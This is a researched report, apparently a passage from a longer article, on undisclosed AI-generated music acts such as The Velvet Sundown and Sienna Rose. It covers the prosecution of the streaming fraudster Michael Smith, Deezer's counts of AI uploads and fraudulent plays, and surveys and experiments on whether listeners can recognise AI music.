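The makers themselves published very little. Before July they presented the four invented men as a real band, which was deceptive regardless of what Boucher did. On July 2, after the *Rolling Stone* interview, they accused someone of trying to "hijack the identity" of the band and denied any connection with Frelon. They also disputed his claims about their use of AI, according to Blunt's *The Velvet Sundown's "Spokesperson" Is As Fake As The AI 'Band'*. That seems to be the closest they came to a denial of their own.

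On July 5, the makers of The Velvet Sundown rewrote its biography to call it "a synthetic music project guided by human creative direction" and said that AI had supported its composition, vocals and images. AFP's *'We're AI,' popular indie rock band admits* (2025) reported that they also described all of the "characters, stories, music, voices and lyrics" as generated with AI tools. Berklee's explainer *The Velvet Sundown* dates the change to July 3. The Fader's date of July 5 is more likely, because Blunt, writing after Boucher's confession, still described the makers as disputing his account.

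They also called the project an "ongoing artistic provocation", but nothing they are known to have published before the press coverage suggests that they planned to reveal the use of AI. The phrase "human creative direction" is also vague, since it could mean weeks of choosing and editing or a few typed requests.

The number of monthly listeners kept rising through the scandal and fell once it was over:

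| Date | Monthly listeners | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late June 2025 | almost 350,000 | MusicRadar |
| June 28 | over 400,000 | Stereogum |
| June 30 | over 550,000 | Stereogum |
| About July 3 | over 800,000 | Blunt |
| July 8 | over 1 million | AFP |
| After July 14 | over 1.4 million | Berklee |
| February 2026 | about 167,000 | Chameleon |

The first 300,000 or so came before most of the press coverage, so playlists, recommendations and perhaps bots probably produced them. Curiosity explains much of the rest. In an NPR report carried by GBH, Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, said that plays of acts like this one jump when the media report on them and soon fall again. "Dust on the Wind" had more than three million plays by September 2025, according to *AI impact on the music industry* (2025), a Technical University of Madrid blog post. At Spotify's usual payouts, that is worth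 roughly $9,000 to $15,000, while a Suno subscription cost between $8 and $24 a month.

A third album, *Paper Sun Rebellion*, came out on July 14, and no other had followed by February 2026. Boucher, the CBC reporter and several others spent weeks looking for the people responsible. Their leads included an internet address in Italy, a man who had posted all the lyrics on the website Genius, and a self-described manager on a farm in Vermont who answered questions in riddles, but none of these revealed who was responsible.

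### Four later acts

Xania Monet is an invented R&B singer. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into finished recordings. In late 2025 the act topped *Billboard*'s R&B Digital Song Sales chart and entered its Hot R&B Songs chart. Jones has discussed her method in public, so her use of AI was already known by the time most people heard of the act. But a listener who knew only the singer's name and picture could easily take the voice for a human one.

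Far less is known about Breaking Rust, an AI country act whose song "Walk My Walk" topped a *Billboard* chart of country song downloads in the United States in November 2025. So few people still buy downloads that about 3,000 purchases were enough, according to press reports at the time. A small group of buyers can therefore move the chart, and it is a poor measure of how many people listen to a song.

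On December 1, 2025, Boucher claimed to have created Breaking Rust too, along with several other AI acts. There is little reason to believe him, because he had already retracted a similar claim about The Velvet Sundown, and he told Chameleon that the real people behind bands such as Breaking Rust keep escaping discovery. The makers do not seem to have explained publicly how they produced the songs.

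The uploader behind Sienna Rose appears to have tested three versions of the singer on the public. At least 45 songs came out under that name between September and December 2025, about one every three days. The singer was first presented as a red-haired white woman with a singer-songwriter's repertoire, then as a brunette, and then as a Black woman singing R&B. After the R&B songs caught on, the uploader removed the other two versions from most services. Because the singer's appearance changed along with the music, this looks more like market research than an artist changing her style.

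By January 2026 Sienna Rose had more than three million monthly listeners and three songs on Spotify's Viral 50 chart for the United States. The act's biography described an anonymous neo-soul singer and did not mention AI. The actress and singer Selena Gomez brought the act to wider attention by using one of the songs in a post about the Golden Globe awards. She later removed the song.

Listeners and journalists gathered evidence that Sienna Rose was AI-generated, much as they had with The Velvet Sundown. She had never performed live and had not answered interview requests. In TikTok videos, viewers saw her teeth merge and her hair move unnaturally. Deezer's software flagged many of her songs, and the company told the BBC it was certain they were AI-generated. Unlike the makers of The Velvet Sundown, whoever was behind Sienna Rose had not admitted anything when this coverage appeared, and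 nobody had identified them.

IngaRose, another invented R&B singer, released "Celebrate Me" on March 31, 2026. By April 17, the song had reached number one on the American and global iTunes sales charts, and TikTok users had put it in more than 300,000 videos. It did much worse on the streaming charts, and critics suspected that bulk purchases or bots had boosted its sales. The TikTok videos show that at least some of the interest was genuine, though the sales could still have been manipulated.

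The disclosure was in the account's Instagram biography, which listed "Human written lyrics" and said the "stems & arrangement" had been "refined using Suno". (Stems are the separate recordings of each voice or instrument that make up a track.) Journalists described the music as produced with Suno, and there is no known singer. If that description is right, the vocals were AI-generated, and "refined" considerably understated Suno's role by suggesting that people had made the recording and then polished it with AI. People who bought the song on iTunes or heard it on TikTok would not have seen the notice unless they looked up the account.

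The entertainment site Showbiz411 traced IngaRose to Dallas Little, a producer in Greenville, South Carolina, whom it also named as the person behind the AI blues singer Eddie Dalton. It relied on similar production and overlapping release patterns. That evidence is weaker than the songwriting records Swedish reporters used to identify the composers of playlist music, because two people using the same generator could easily produce songs that sound alike.

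### Copies of real singers

Streaming services have acted much faster when AI music used the voice or name of a real person. The best-known example is "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd. An anonymous producer calling himself Ghostwriter977 released it on April 4, 2023, and posted a snippet on TikTok on April 15. Two days later, Universal Music Group filed takedown notices. By then the song had 600,000 streams on Spotify, which the BBC estimated were worth at least $1,888.

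Universal did not own the song, which Ghostwriter977 had written and produced himself. Copyright protects particular recordings and compositions but not the sound of a person's voice. But the track opened with a short spoken tag that the producer Metro Boomin uses to sign his work, and The Verge, a technology news site, found that Universal may have been able to base its claim on that tag. If so, the takedown depended on a few seconds of borrowed audio that a more careful imitator could have left out.

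In July 2025 the technology site 404 Media reported that someone had placed an AI-generated song on the Spotify page of Blaze Foley, a country songwriter who died in 1989, and that another had appeared on the page of Guy Clark, who died in 2016. This is possible because the uploader tells the distributor which existing profile a release belongs to. A living artist might notice a strange new single within hours, but a dead artist depends on heirs or a small record label to spot it. After 404 Media asked about the Foley song, Spotify removed it for breaking its rule against deceptive impersonation.

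That rule covers copying another creator's name, image or description, or posing as a person or organization in order to mislead. The September 2025 policy made explicit that it also covers cloning a singer's voice without permission. Both forms involve taking the identity of someone who already exists, and the singer, an heir or a record company usually has a reason to complain.

An invented band does not impersonate a real artist, so nobody has standing to object. The Velvet Sundown imitated the sound of 1970s rock, and its name recalls The Velvet Underground, but it did not take another act's identity. NPR concluded in 2025 that the band's makers were not technically violating any Spotify rule, and the profile stayed up.

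Spotify told NPR that its rules concern "how music is presented to listeners" and that it would penalize or take down content that misleads them. Taken literally, that policy could cover a band with four nonexistent members and a fake quotation from *Billboard*, but Spotify left the biography alone until the band's makers rewrote it.

According to Chameleon, other acts have since appeared on Spotify with the same pictures as The Velvet Sundown and the same or similar names. The Velvet Sundown's anonymous makers could presumably ask Spotify to remove these acts under the impersonation rule.

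## Mass uploads of AI-generated tracks and streaming fraud

Some uploaders of AI music don't need human listeners, unlike the makers of The Velvet Sundown and Sienna Rose, who needed people to like their songs. These uploaders publish tracks in bulk under invented names, use bots to play them and collect the royalties. They have a strong reason to hide the AI, because marking a thousand tracks from an unknown uploader as AI-made would invite checks. The invented artists are ghost artists too, but they usually have no life story, because the uploaders don't want anyone to take an interest in them.

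### How cheap tracks and fake plays earn money

The scheme has four steps:

1. The uploader gets hold of a large number of tracks and sends them to streaming services through distributors, under many artist names.
2. Bots using what look like ordinary listeners' accounts play the tracks.
3. The service counts these plays with everyone else's, so part of the royalty pool goes to the uploader.
4. The uploader spends some of the money on more accounts and tracks and keeps the rest.

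A paid account that plays music nonstop can bring in several times the price of its subscription. Michael Smith, an American sentenced for such a scheme in October 2026, estimated in 2017 that each of his accounts could play 636 songs a day, at about half a cent per play. That comes to roughly $95 a month.

Fraudsters used to upload a few tracks and play them over and over. McEvoy (2025) explains in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*, an article for the magazine of the UN's intellectual property agency, that this is easy to spot because an unknown song by an unknown artist suddenly has millions of plays. Ten million plays are worth roughly $30,000 to $50,000 whether they go to one song or many. Spread over 2,000 songs, they are less conspicuous, because each song gets 5,000 plays, about what a minor working band might get.

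Fraudsters also need to spread the songs over several hundred artist names so that no song or artist stands out. If all 2,000 songs belonged to one artist, that profile would show ten million plays, which would look unusual.

Spreading plays across many songs does little to hide the accounts that make them, because ordinary people sleep and seldom share a taste for the same few thousand obscure songs. Thibault Roucou, Deezer's royalties director, told McEvoy that the company has used AI since 2017 to find suspicious listening behavior and tracks. Deezer also pays royalties at a much lower rate on a user's plays after the first 1,000. Spotify's 1,000-stream minimum stops uploaders from spreading plays too thinly.

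Before AI, the scheme was hard to scale because it needed so many songs. Melissa Morgia of IFPI, the record industry's international trade body, called AI "the ultimate enabler" of streaming fraud because it lets fraudsters operate at a profitable scale without attracting notice. Smith's emails, in which he complained about a shortage of songs, support this.

### The case against Michael Smith

Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, ran his scheme from 2017 to 2024. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), he began with his own small catalog and that of a music publicist. In October 2017 he calculated that his accounts could make 661,440 plays a day, worth $1.2 million a year. He did not have enough music to hide that many plays. "We need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams," he wrote to two associates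 in 2018. He explained to another that if one song gets too many plays, "it comes down".

That year Smith began working with the chief executive of an AI music company and a music promoter, whom the indictment does not name. Under a 2019 contract, each month the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs and Smith would pay it the greater of $2,000 or 15 percent of the streaming revenue. At the minimum payment, a song cost him between 20 cents and $2. By comparison, the ambient musician who recorded for one of Spotify's playlist suppliers got a couple of hundred dollars per track.

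The songs did not have to be good, and few people were going to browse them. The chief executive reminded Smith that they were making "instant music", and did not announce that the software could also generate vocals until August 2020. Smith gave the files randomly generated titles and artist names to make them seem to come from real performers. The artists included "Calm Baseball", "Calorie Event" and "Camel Edible", and one song was called "Zygotic Washstands".

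By June 2019, the AI songs had 88 million streams and were bringing in about $110,000 a month. The bots made 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). In February 2024, Smith boasted of more than four billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019. Those totals work out to about 0.3 cents a stream, within the usual range for real music.

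Prosecutors wrote that a billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would mean only "a couple of times" per song, which is wrong by a factor of thousands. Smith had hundreds of thousands of songs. Four billion streams would average 20,000 per song across 200,000 songs, or 8,000 across 500,000. Over five years and the four services named in the indictment, that is between 400 and 1,000 plays per song, per service, per year, which is unremarkable for a little-known act. These counts are at or below the royalty threshold that Spotify introduced in April 2024, so the rule would probably have cost Smith much of his Spotify income if he spread his plays evenly.

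One distributor warned Smith in March 2018 and told him that October that it would remove his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud in March 2019. In 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, an American nonprofit that pays songwriters streaming royalties, halted his payments. Smith denied wrongdoing each time, and his representatives assured the collective that his works were "human-authored". He continued the scheme for about six years after the first warning, using at least three distributors. *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026), an essay from the American law firm Venable, argues that companies should share fraud warnings, while cautioning that the warnings can be wrong. Spotify, SoundCloud, the distributor TuneCore and others founded the Music Fights Fraud Alliance in 2023 to cooperate in this way.

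The indictment charged Smith with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, wire fraud, and conspiracy to commit money laundering. He pleaded guilty to the first count on March 19, 2026. It carries at most five years in prison, and he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case* (Curcio, 2026). The forfeited amount is the best figure for what he took. Prosecutors had alleged more than $10 million in the indictment, and Smith himself had boasted of $12 million.

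Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on October 6, 2026 (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had sought close to four years. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, calls the case the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States, though Danish courts had already punished one.

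Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had not really affected any artists or songwriters, which prosecutors and industry groups disputed. The lawyers were partly right, because each musician's loss was too small to see on a royalty statement. Eight million dollars over seven years is about $1.2 million a year, and McEvoy puts worldwide streaming revenue in 2024 at over $20 billion. A musician earning $50,000 a year from streaming would have lost about $3 a year to Smith. Musicians as a group still lost the whole $8 million.

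### Deezer's count of AI-generated uploads

Smith relied on one supplier for his tracks, but song generators are now available to everyone. The best public figures on later uploads come from Deezer, which has run its detector on incoming music since January 2025.

| Month | AI-generated tracks uploaded to Deezer per day |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 |
| April 2025 | about 20,000 (18% of all uploads) |
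| November 2025 | 50,000 |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 (44%) |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 (over 50% on peak days) |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 (over 50% on peak days) |

In April 2025, 20,000 AI-generated tracks a day made up 18 percent of uploads, which leaves about 91,000 other tracks a day. The same calculation for April 2026 gives about 95,000. Nearly all the growth in uploads over that year therefore came from AI-generated music. Some of the other tracks will be AI music that the detector missed, though Deezer says it misses very few.

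Growth may have stopped over the summer of 2026, but the October number is weak evidence for that. It comes from a company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), that repeats July's wording almost exactly, so it may not be a fresh count. The announcement also gives a total of 42 million AI-generated tracks detected from January 2025 to August 2026. Deezer counted 13.4 million in 2025, which leaves almost 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 120,000 a day. That is well above the daily upload figures. Deezer does not explain the difference, but it may also have found AI-generated tracks among music it already carried.

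Fully AI-generated tracks make up about half of new uploads to Deezer but get only 1 to 3 percent of streams, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). This gap doesn't show that AI songs are wildly unpopular, because the uploads are one day's new music while the streams include decades of hits. New songs by unknown human musicians also get a tiny share of listening, and Deezer does not publish that share for comparison.

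### What fake plays take from musicians

Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 percent across its whole catalog. It does not pay royalties on the fraudulent streams it detects.

Suppose a service has 1,000 streams, 20 of them of AI-generated tracks. At Deezer's rate, 17 of those 20 are fake. If the service removes the 17, AI-generated tracks account for three of the remaining 983 streams and receive about 0.3 percent of payouts. If it removes none, they receive 2 percent. A musician who would earn $1,000 without any AI-generated tracks on the service gets about $997 in the first case and $980 in the second, assuming the AI streams don't replace other listening.

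The difference depends almost entirely on whether the service detects fake plays. Recognizing AI music helps find suspicious tracks, but a service that caught every fake play would get the same 0.3 percent without knowing how any song was made.

By the same numbers, most streaming fraud on Deezer does not involve AI-generated music. Of the 1,000 streams, 80 are fraudulent, and only 17 of those are on AI-generated tracks. The other 63 are on music that Deezer does not identify as AI-generated, and may come from musicians trying to look more popular than they are. Even if AI-generated tracks drew 3 percent of streams, they would account for less than a third of the fraud.

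Worldwide estimates are much rougher. Morgan Hayduk, co-chief executive of the streaming-fraud detection company Beatdapp, told McEvoy that every percentage point of market share is worth a couple of hundred million dollars and that the industry loses at least a billion. A billion dollars is about 5 percent of streaming revenue. Given Deezer's 8 percent, that would be plausible for all kinds of fraud combined if services caught little of it, but it looks too high for losses to AI-generated music alone. Hayduk started from the share of uploads that are AI-generated, which is a poor guide to their share of plays, and Beatdapp's business depends on companies worrying about fraud.

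### What the data cannot show

Deezer excludes AI-generated tracks from its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why their share of streams is so low. The Velvet Sundown probably found much of its audience on Spotify through recommendations, so AI-generated tracks should get few genuine plays on a service that doesn't recommend them. Their share of streams could be higher on other services than the 1 to 3 percent on Deezer.

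The policy also inflates the 85 percent. People often need recommendations to find a track and bots do not, so the policy reduces genuine plays but not fake ones. In the example, 17 of the 20 streams were fake. If recommendations raised the genuine streams from three to ten, the fraudulent share would fall from 85 to 63 percent with the same amount of fraud.

Deezer calls it "evident" that the main purpose of uploading AI-generated tracks is fraud, but its figures do not establish this because they count plays, not uploaders. A few operators with bots could produce most of the plays, while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that almost nobody hears. "Up to 85 percent" is also an upper limit, and Deezer does not give the average.

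There is some evidence that people on other services do listen to AI-generated music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that more than 53,000 people joined Deezer in October 2026, many of them bringing playlists from a competitor, and that nearly 57 percent already had at least one AI-generated track. Because a single track is enough to count, the figure measures how many people AI music has reached, not how much they play it.

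Tubefilter's *Spotify is cracking down on AI slop* (2026) reports an estimate from SlopTracker, which monitors AI music uploaders. SlopTracker claims that 49 of them have taken about $2.5 million from musicians, or about $51,000 each on average, because people play the uploaders' tracks instead. If the estimate is right, an AI act with real listeners can make decent money without fraud, although the total is only 0.025 percent of what Spotify paid out in 2024.

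Deezer also has a commercial interest in detecting AI-generated music. Since January 2026 it has licensed its detector to other companies, and *Billboard* uses it to identify AI-generated tracks in its charts. The detector is easier to sell when the problem is larger. That doesn't justify dismissing Deezer's counts, but figures from a second service would be a useful check.

Spotify, which has far more listeners, has not published a comparable share of streams. In September 2025 the company said, without giving a number, that engagement with AI-generated music was minimal and did not meaningfully affect human artists' income, according to the news aggregator Particle News. If AI-generated tracks earned 0.3 percent of Spotify's $10 billion in annual payouts, that would be $30 million, and 2 percent would be $200 million.

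### What Deezer and Spotify remove

Until July 2026 Deezer mostly left AI-generated tracks on the service, but didn't recommend them or pay royalties for fake plays. It then announced that it would delete tracks used for streaming fraud and those nobody had streamed for at least six months, while other AI-generated tracks could stay. Deletion hurts a fraudster more than losing one month's royalties, because they have to replace the track. The six-month rule also affects hobbyists, who can lose their AI-generated songs because nobody played them.

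In September 2025, Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million "spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months, a period "marked by the explosion of generative AI tools", as quoted in BetaNews' *Spotify removes 75 million spam tracks and introduces stronger AI rules*. The total includes other kinds of spam, and Spotify does not say how many of the tracks were AI-generated. People can also make spam without AI by uploading the same recording many times with altered titles, or by cutting rain sounds into pieces just over 30 seconds long.

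Spotify repeated the number in a statement on October 20, 2026, and some headlines presented it as new. EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) notes that the company did not say what period the number covered. It is probably the 2025 figure again, so adding the two would count the same tracks twice.

The statement's new figure was more than 50 million tracks withheld from recommendations in 2026. Schlinger (2026), in *Spotify verbannt im laufenden Jahr 50 Millionen KI-Tracks aus Empfehlungen*, described them as probably AI-generated, while EconoTimes reported that Spotify categorized them as spam or "slop" (low-effort AI content). The broader description is safer because Spotify does not rely on AI detection alone. It combines outside detection tools with upload patterns, metadata and listeners' reactions, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls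 Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026).

A track withheld from recommendations may remain on Spotify, where people can still search for it or add it to their own playlists, and legitimate plays still earn royalties. Bots can play it too, so the measure limits fraud only to the extent that Spotify can recognize fake plays. The company has not published what share of its streams it finds to be artificial.

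## Whether listeners can tell, and how they react when they find out

An AI act that hides its use of AI can keep a human audience if listeners don't notice, or if they notice and don't mind. Most press coverage of whether they notice relies on one figure from a survey that the market research company Ipsos ran for Deezer in October 2025. Deezer announced that 97 percent of people could not tell AI-generated music from human-made music. DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) and several other reports repeated the claim in nearly those words.

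### What the 97 percent figure measures

Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. It played them three tracks, two AI-generated and one human-made, and asked which, if any, were entirely AI-generated. O'Brien reports in The Verge article *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that anyone who misjudged even one track counted as failing. The 97 percent who failed therefore include people who got two out of three right.

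Listeners did worse than they would have by guessing. People flipping a coin for each of the three tracks would get all three right 12.5 percent of the time. That would be 1,125 of the 9,000 people, but only about 270 passed. The gap is too large to be bad luck, so many listeners must have leaned toward the wrong answer on at least one track. A "don't know" option would also have lowered the pass rate, but Wendel, who wrote Deezer's announcement, does not mention one.

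The pass rate doesn't show how often people misjudged a single track, because very different patterns of answers would all produce the same 97 percent:

| What the people who failed might have done | Share of all single judgments that would be right |
|---|---|
| Got all three tracks wrong | 3% |
| Called all three tracks human | 35% |
| Missed only one track | 68% |

The second pattern would mean that AI music sounds human to most people. The third would mean that most people are fairly good at telling AI music from human music, but that nearly everyone misjudged one track. Results for the individual tracks would settle the question, but Deezer's announcement doesn't give them.

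The choice of tracks may have helped mislead people. All three were rock, and the human one was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Popular advice from Reddit, collected in Sayers's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* (2026), is to spot AI music by listening for dull treble and signs of file compression. A listener who followed this advice could easily have suspected that the 1970 recording was AI-made.

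O'Brien got the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. One person judged all three correctly, and 13 of the group's 30 answers (43 percent) were right. Guessing would give about 15, too small a difference to rule out guessing in a test of this size. Several listeners said one song was so terrible and so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and answered that it was real. That would push scores below chance, but it would happen only in a test, because people don't expect a trick when they put on a playlist.

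The survey therefore supports only the conclusion that most people could not reliably tell which of these three rock tracks were AI-generated. Some of those who passed were probably guessing too, so it doesn't show that 3 percent of people can recognize AI music, which is what the headline of Sayers' article implies. Among the participants, 71 percent said the result surprised them and 52 percent felt uncomfortable that they couldn't tell the difference.

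### A test with pairs of songs

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a more careful experiment at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil. They played listeners pairs of songs, one AI-generated and one human-made, without saying that every pair was mixed. Listeners could pick either song as the AI-generated one, or answer "both", "neither" or "cannot say".

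Suno users, not the researchers, made the AI songs and posted them on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025. The human songs came from independent artists on the music site Jamendo, in a collection that dates from 2019, before Suno existed.

Each participant judged two kinds of pair, in random order. Two pairs combined songs at random from a pool of ten, so a metal song might be paired with a pop song. The other two came from a set of ten pairs that the researchers matched for similarity, first using software that compares recordings and then choosing by hand. This design, called a crossover trial, ensures that a difference in results between the two kinds of pair cannot come from one group of listeners being better at the task.

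A fifth pair, the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song whose first line stated that it was not human, tested whether people were paying attention. Of the 653 people who logged in, 504 reached this pair, and 337 knew the Beethoven and answered correctly. The researchers also excluded anyone who already knew one of the other songs, which left 308 people and 1,232 answers.

When listeners picked one song from a random pair as AI-generated, they were right 53 percent of the time, which is statistically no better than guessing. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66 percent of the time, and 75 percent when the researchers counted only songs with lyrics. A likely reason is that two songs in the same style differ mainly in the voice and the production, while a metal song and a pop song differ in so many ways that it is hard to know which differences matter.

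These percentages cover only the answers that named one song, which made up 57 percent of the total. In 20 percent of cases people thought both songs were AI-generated, in 16 percent they thought neither was, and in 7 percent they could not decide. None of these answers was correct, so listeners were right in only about 34 percent of all cases.

The advantage of similar pairs is also less certain than the gap between 53 and 66 percent suggests. In the researchers' main statistical model, which allows for some pairs being harder than others, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Simpler models gave much stronger results. With only ten pairs in one set and ten songs in the other, a few unusually easy or hard songs could strongly affect the result.

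Some listeners did better than others:

- People who had played an instrument for more than ten years were clearly better than those with less than a year's practice.
- The third of participants who already knew about AI music services also did better, and younger people beat older ones.
- Formal musical education didn't help once the researchers accounted for years of playing.

Participants could also explain their choices, and 140 of them left 317 comments. Those who answered correctly were more likely to mention the voice, the sound or technical qualities of the recording. One took the singer's breath hitting the microphone on p's and b's as a sign that the singer was human. Others noticed robotic voices, noise at the end of each word, or poor use of stereo. Many also judged the lyrics and attributed nonsensical ones to AI, though human songwriters write nonsensical lyrics too.

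This sample probably did better than the general public would. The researchers recruited volunteers partly through a university's computer science and music departments, the median age was 27, and the Beethoven question screened out people who did not know the piece. All of the participants knew that AI might be involved. A subscriber who hears one unfamiliar song between two familiar ones gets no such warning and usually has no reason to wonder whether AI made it.

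Instrumental music lacks a voice, one of the most useful clues to whether a track is AI-made. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) asked 59 people to rate AI-generated pieces from 1 ("definitely AI") to 6 ("definitely human"). Pieces from Suno averaged 3.64, slightly on the human side of the midpoint, and those from a rival generator, Stable Audio, averaged 2.88. Swing, soul and soft rock were rated most human, and dubstep, pop-punk and trance least. Most of the differences between genres were too small to be sure of, but they fit the success of AI acts such as The Velvet Sundown and Sienna Rose in soft rock and soul.

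These experiments used older generators. Stammer and colleagues used Suno version 3.5, and the Brazilian study included no songs posted after February 2025. Better generators should make AI music harder to recognize, but people who knew about AI music were better at spotting it, and more people now know about it. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 32 percent said they had never listened to AI-generated music, down from 39 percent a year earlier. It is unclear which effect is stronger, so the 53 and 66 percent figures may not hold for songs released in late 2026.

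### What people say they want

Ipsos repeated its survey for Deezer in 2026, again with 9,000 people in the same eight countries. Wendel reported the results in November, and *Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, 2026), an article in the German trade magazine MusikWoche, adds some details. The first and last rows of this table cover everyone surveyed, and the other rows cover only people who use streaming services.

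| Opinion about AI-generated music | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It should carry a clear AI label | 80% | 80% |
| Would like to know when a service recommends it | 73% | 72% |
| Would like to filter it out | 45% | 41% |
| Would skip it without listening | 40% | 43% |
| Would listen at least once, out of curiosity | 66% | 61% |
| It threatens musicians' livelihoods | 70% | 69% |

The 80 percent for 2026 also covers AI-assisted music, so people want labels on much more than ghost artists.

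About twice as many respondents wanted labels as wanted to filter AI music out, a gap too large for the wording of the questions to explain. Many people who want to know what they are hearing would not necessarily stop listening. However, survey respondents tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, such as that something should carry a label, and Deezer has a commercial interest in the results. The answers are also not entirely consistent. In 2025, 66 percent said they would listen once and 40 percent said they would skip without listening, so at least 6 percent said both.

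Opinions also depend on what AI replaces. In 2026, 54 percent found it unacceptable for their favorite artist to create a whole track with little human involvement, while 45 percent accepted the use of AI to produce, mix or master one. In Germany, according to Schwarzkopp, 57 percent objected to a favorite act using a voice that was not its own. Bain's *In an AI Age, People Still Want the Radio Star* reports similar views among Americans surveyed in May 2025. About 62 percent were less likely to engage with music made wholly or partly by AI, or would not engage with it at all, yet most were open to artists using AI as a creative tool, such as for developing a song or improving how the vocals sound. These answers are hard to reconcile if "partly" includes such help, but people may assume that a musician is still in charge when AI is called a "tool" and not when music is called "generated".

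In Deezer's 2026 survey of eight countries, 61 percent of Brazilians considered AI a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35 percent overall. In the United States the figure was 37 percent, down 17 points in a year.

Luminate, a company that sells data on music and entertainment, found a decline over a shorter period. Net interest in AI music fell from −13 percent in May 2025 to −20 percent in November, according to *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. The story uses the word "interest", but Audrey Schomer, who wrote Luminate's report, explained the score in terms of comfort, saying that people were more likely to feel uncomfortable than comfortable with AI use. A person can be comfortable with AI music and have no interest in it. The story does not give the sample size or the exact question.

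A net score can make a change sound larger than it is. About a third of the people surveyed were indifferent. If that share was the same in both surveys and everyone else took a side, the fall from −13 to −20 would mean that the uncomfortable share rose from roughly 40 to 43 percent and the comfortable share fell from roughly 27 to 23 percent. Three or four people in every hundred would have changed sides, which fits Schomer's remark that the decline came from people who moved from positive to negative.

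Luminate's figures cover music made partly with AI, such as songs with AI-written lyrics, and music made wholly by AI, which people viewed more negatively. They particularly disliked the use of AI to make new songs in the style of an existing artist. Opinions worsened most among the youngest listeners. Luminate did not ask why, but Schomer suggested that young people might have heard musicians campaign against AI, be tired of AI in general, or be worried about finding work.

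### What listeners do

Surveys cannot show how people behave when they learn that a song they like is AI-generated, and many people who have such a song don't know it. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no AI-generated music. Yet nearly 57 percent of new Deezer subscribers that October had at least one AI-generated track. The figures describe different groups, so Deezer was wrong to present the second as a correction of the first. But if the new subscribers were as likely as the surveyed users to believe they had none, at least 31 percent of them had an AI-generated track and didn't know it.

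Deezer and Apple Music have both published figures on how much people listen to AI-generated music. Fully AI-generated tracks reportedly make up about a third of Apple Music's monthly uploads but less than 0.5 percent of listening (Barmack, 2026, *Apple Music's Big AI Test*). Barmack concludes that AI songs aren't winning people over, because fans fall in love with artists and not only with songs. As on Deezer, the low share is weak evidence by itself, because new uploads compete with decades of hits. But Apple's figure suggests that low listening is not peculiar to Deezer.

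On Deezer, AI-generated tracks accounted for about 0.5 percent of streams in November 2025 and for 1 to 3 percent in 2026, but much of that growth may come from bots. Deezer judged up to 70 percent of these streams fraudulent at the time of the first figure, and later up to 85 percent. If fraud was at the maximum in both periods, genuine listening to AI-generated tracks made up 0.15 percent of all streams in 2025 and 0.15 to 0.45 percent in 2026, so it may have tripled or not grown at all.

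Of the exposed acts, The Velvet Sundown has the best-documented audience. It kept growing for a while after the makers admitted using AI in July 2025, but most of it had gone by February 2026. Monthly streams of the act's best-known song, "Dust on the Wind", also fell. They averaged about a million until September 2025, when the total stood at just over three million. Sayers put the total at nearly five million in late August 2026, so the song had averaged under 200,000 streams a month since the previous September.

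Most of this decline probably has causes other than a backlash. Many people listened only out of curiosity and had no reason to continue. Songs by human bands also lose listeners after a burst of publicity, though there is no comparable human band against which to measure the rate. Spotify may also have recommended the songs less often. The plays that continued are more informative. More than a year after the band's biography disclosed the use of AI, people were still playing the song, or leaving it on a playlist without ever having learned that it was made with AI.

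Other acts kept an audience after their use of AI became known. Xania Monet, whose creator has openly discussed using Suno, got a multimillion-dollar record deal from Hallwood Media in the fall of 2025, according to Michigan Public. A deal that size suggests the label expected people to keep listening, though it could be wrong.

Organized protest has come mostly from musicians. In February 2026 several artists' rights groups published an open letter called "Say No To Suno", arguing that AI music dilutes the royalties of the artists whose work it was trained on. The R&B singer SZA told the magazine i-D in March that she felt "at war" with AI. She objected that AI covers of new songs appear almost at once, and that AI music imitating Black artists often amounts to "weird, stereotypical struggle music". Protests by listeners have been smaller and more scattered, such as the TikTok videos that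 scrutinized Sienna Rose's teeth and hair, which also brought the act more attention.

Follows and canceled subscriptions would be better evidence of attachment or anger than single streams, but the published figures for these acts are mostly streams and monthly listeners. According to Wendel, Deezer said in October 2026 that before the end of the year it would add a switch that lets users exclude AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from their searches. If Deezer publishes how many people turn it on, that number will be better evidence of demand for a filter than the 41 percent who say they would like one.

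### The same music under different descriptions

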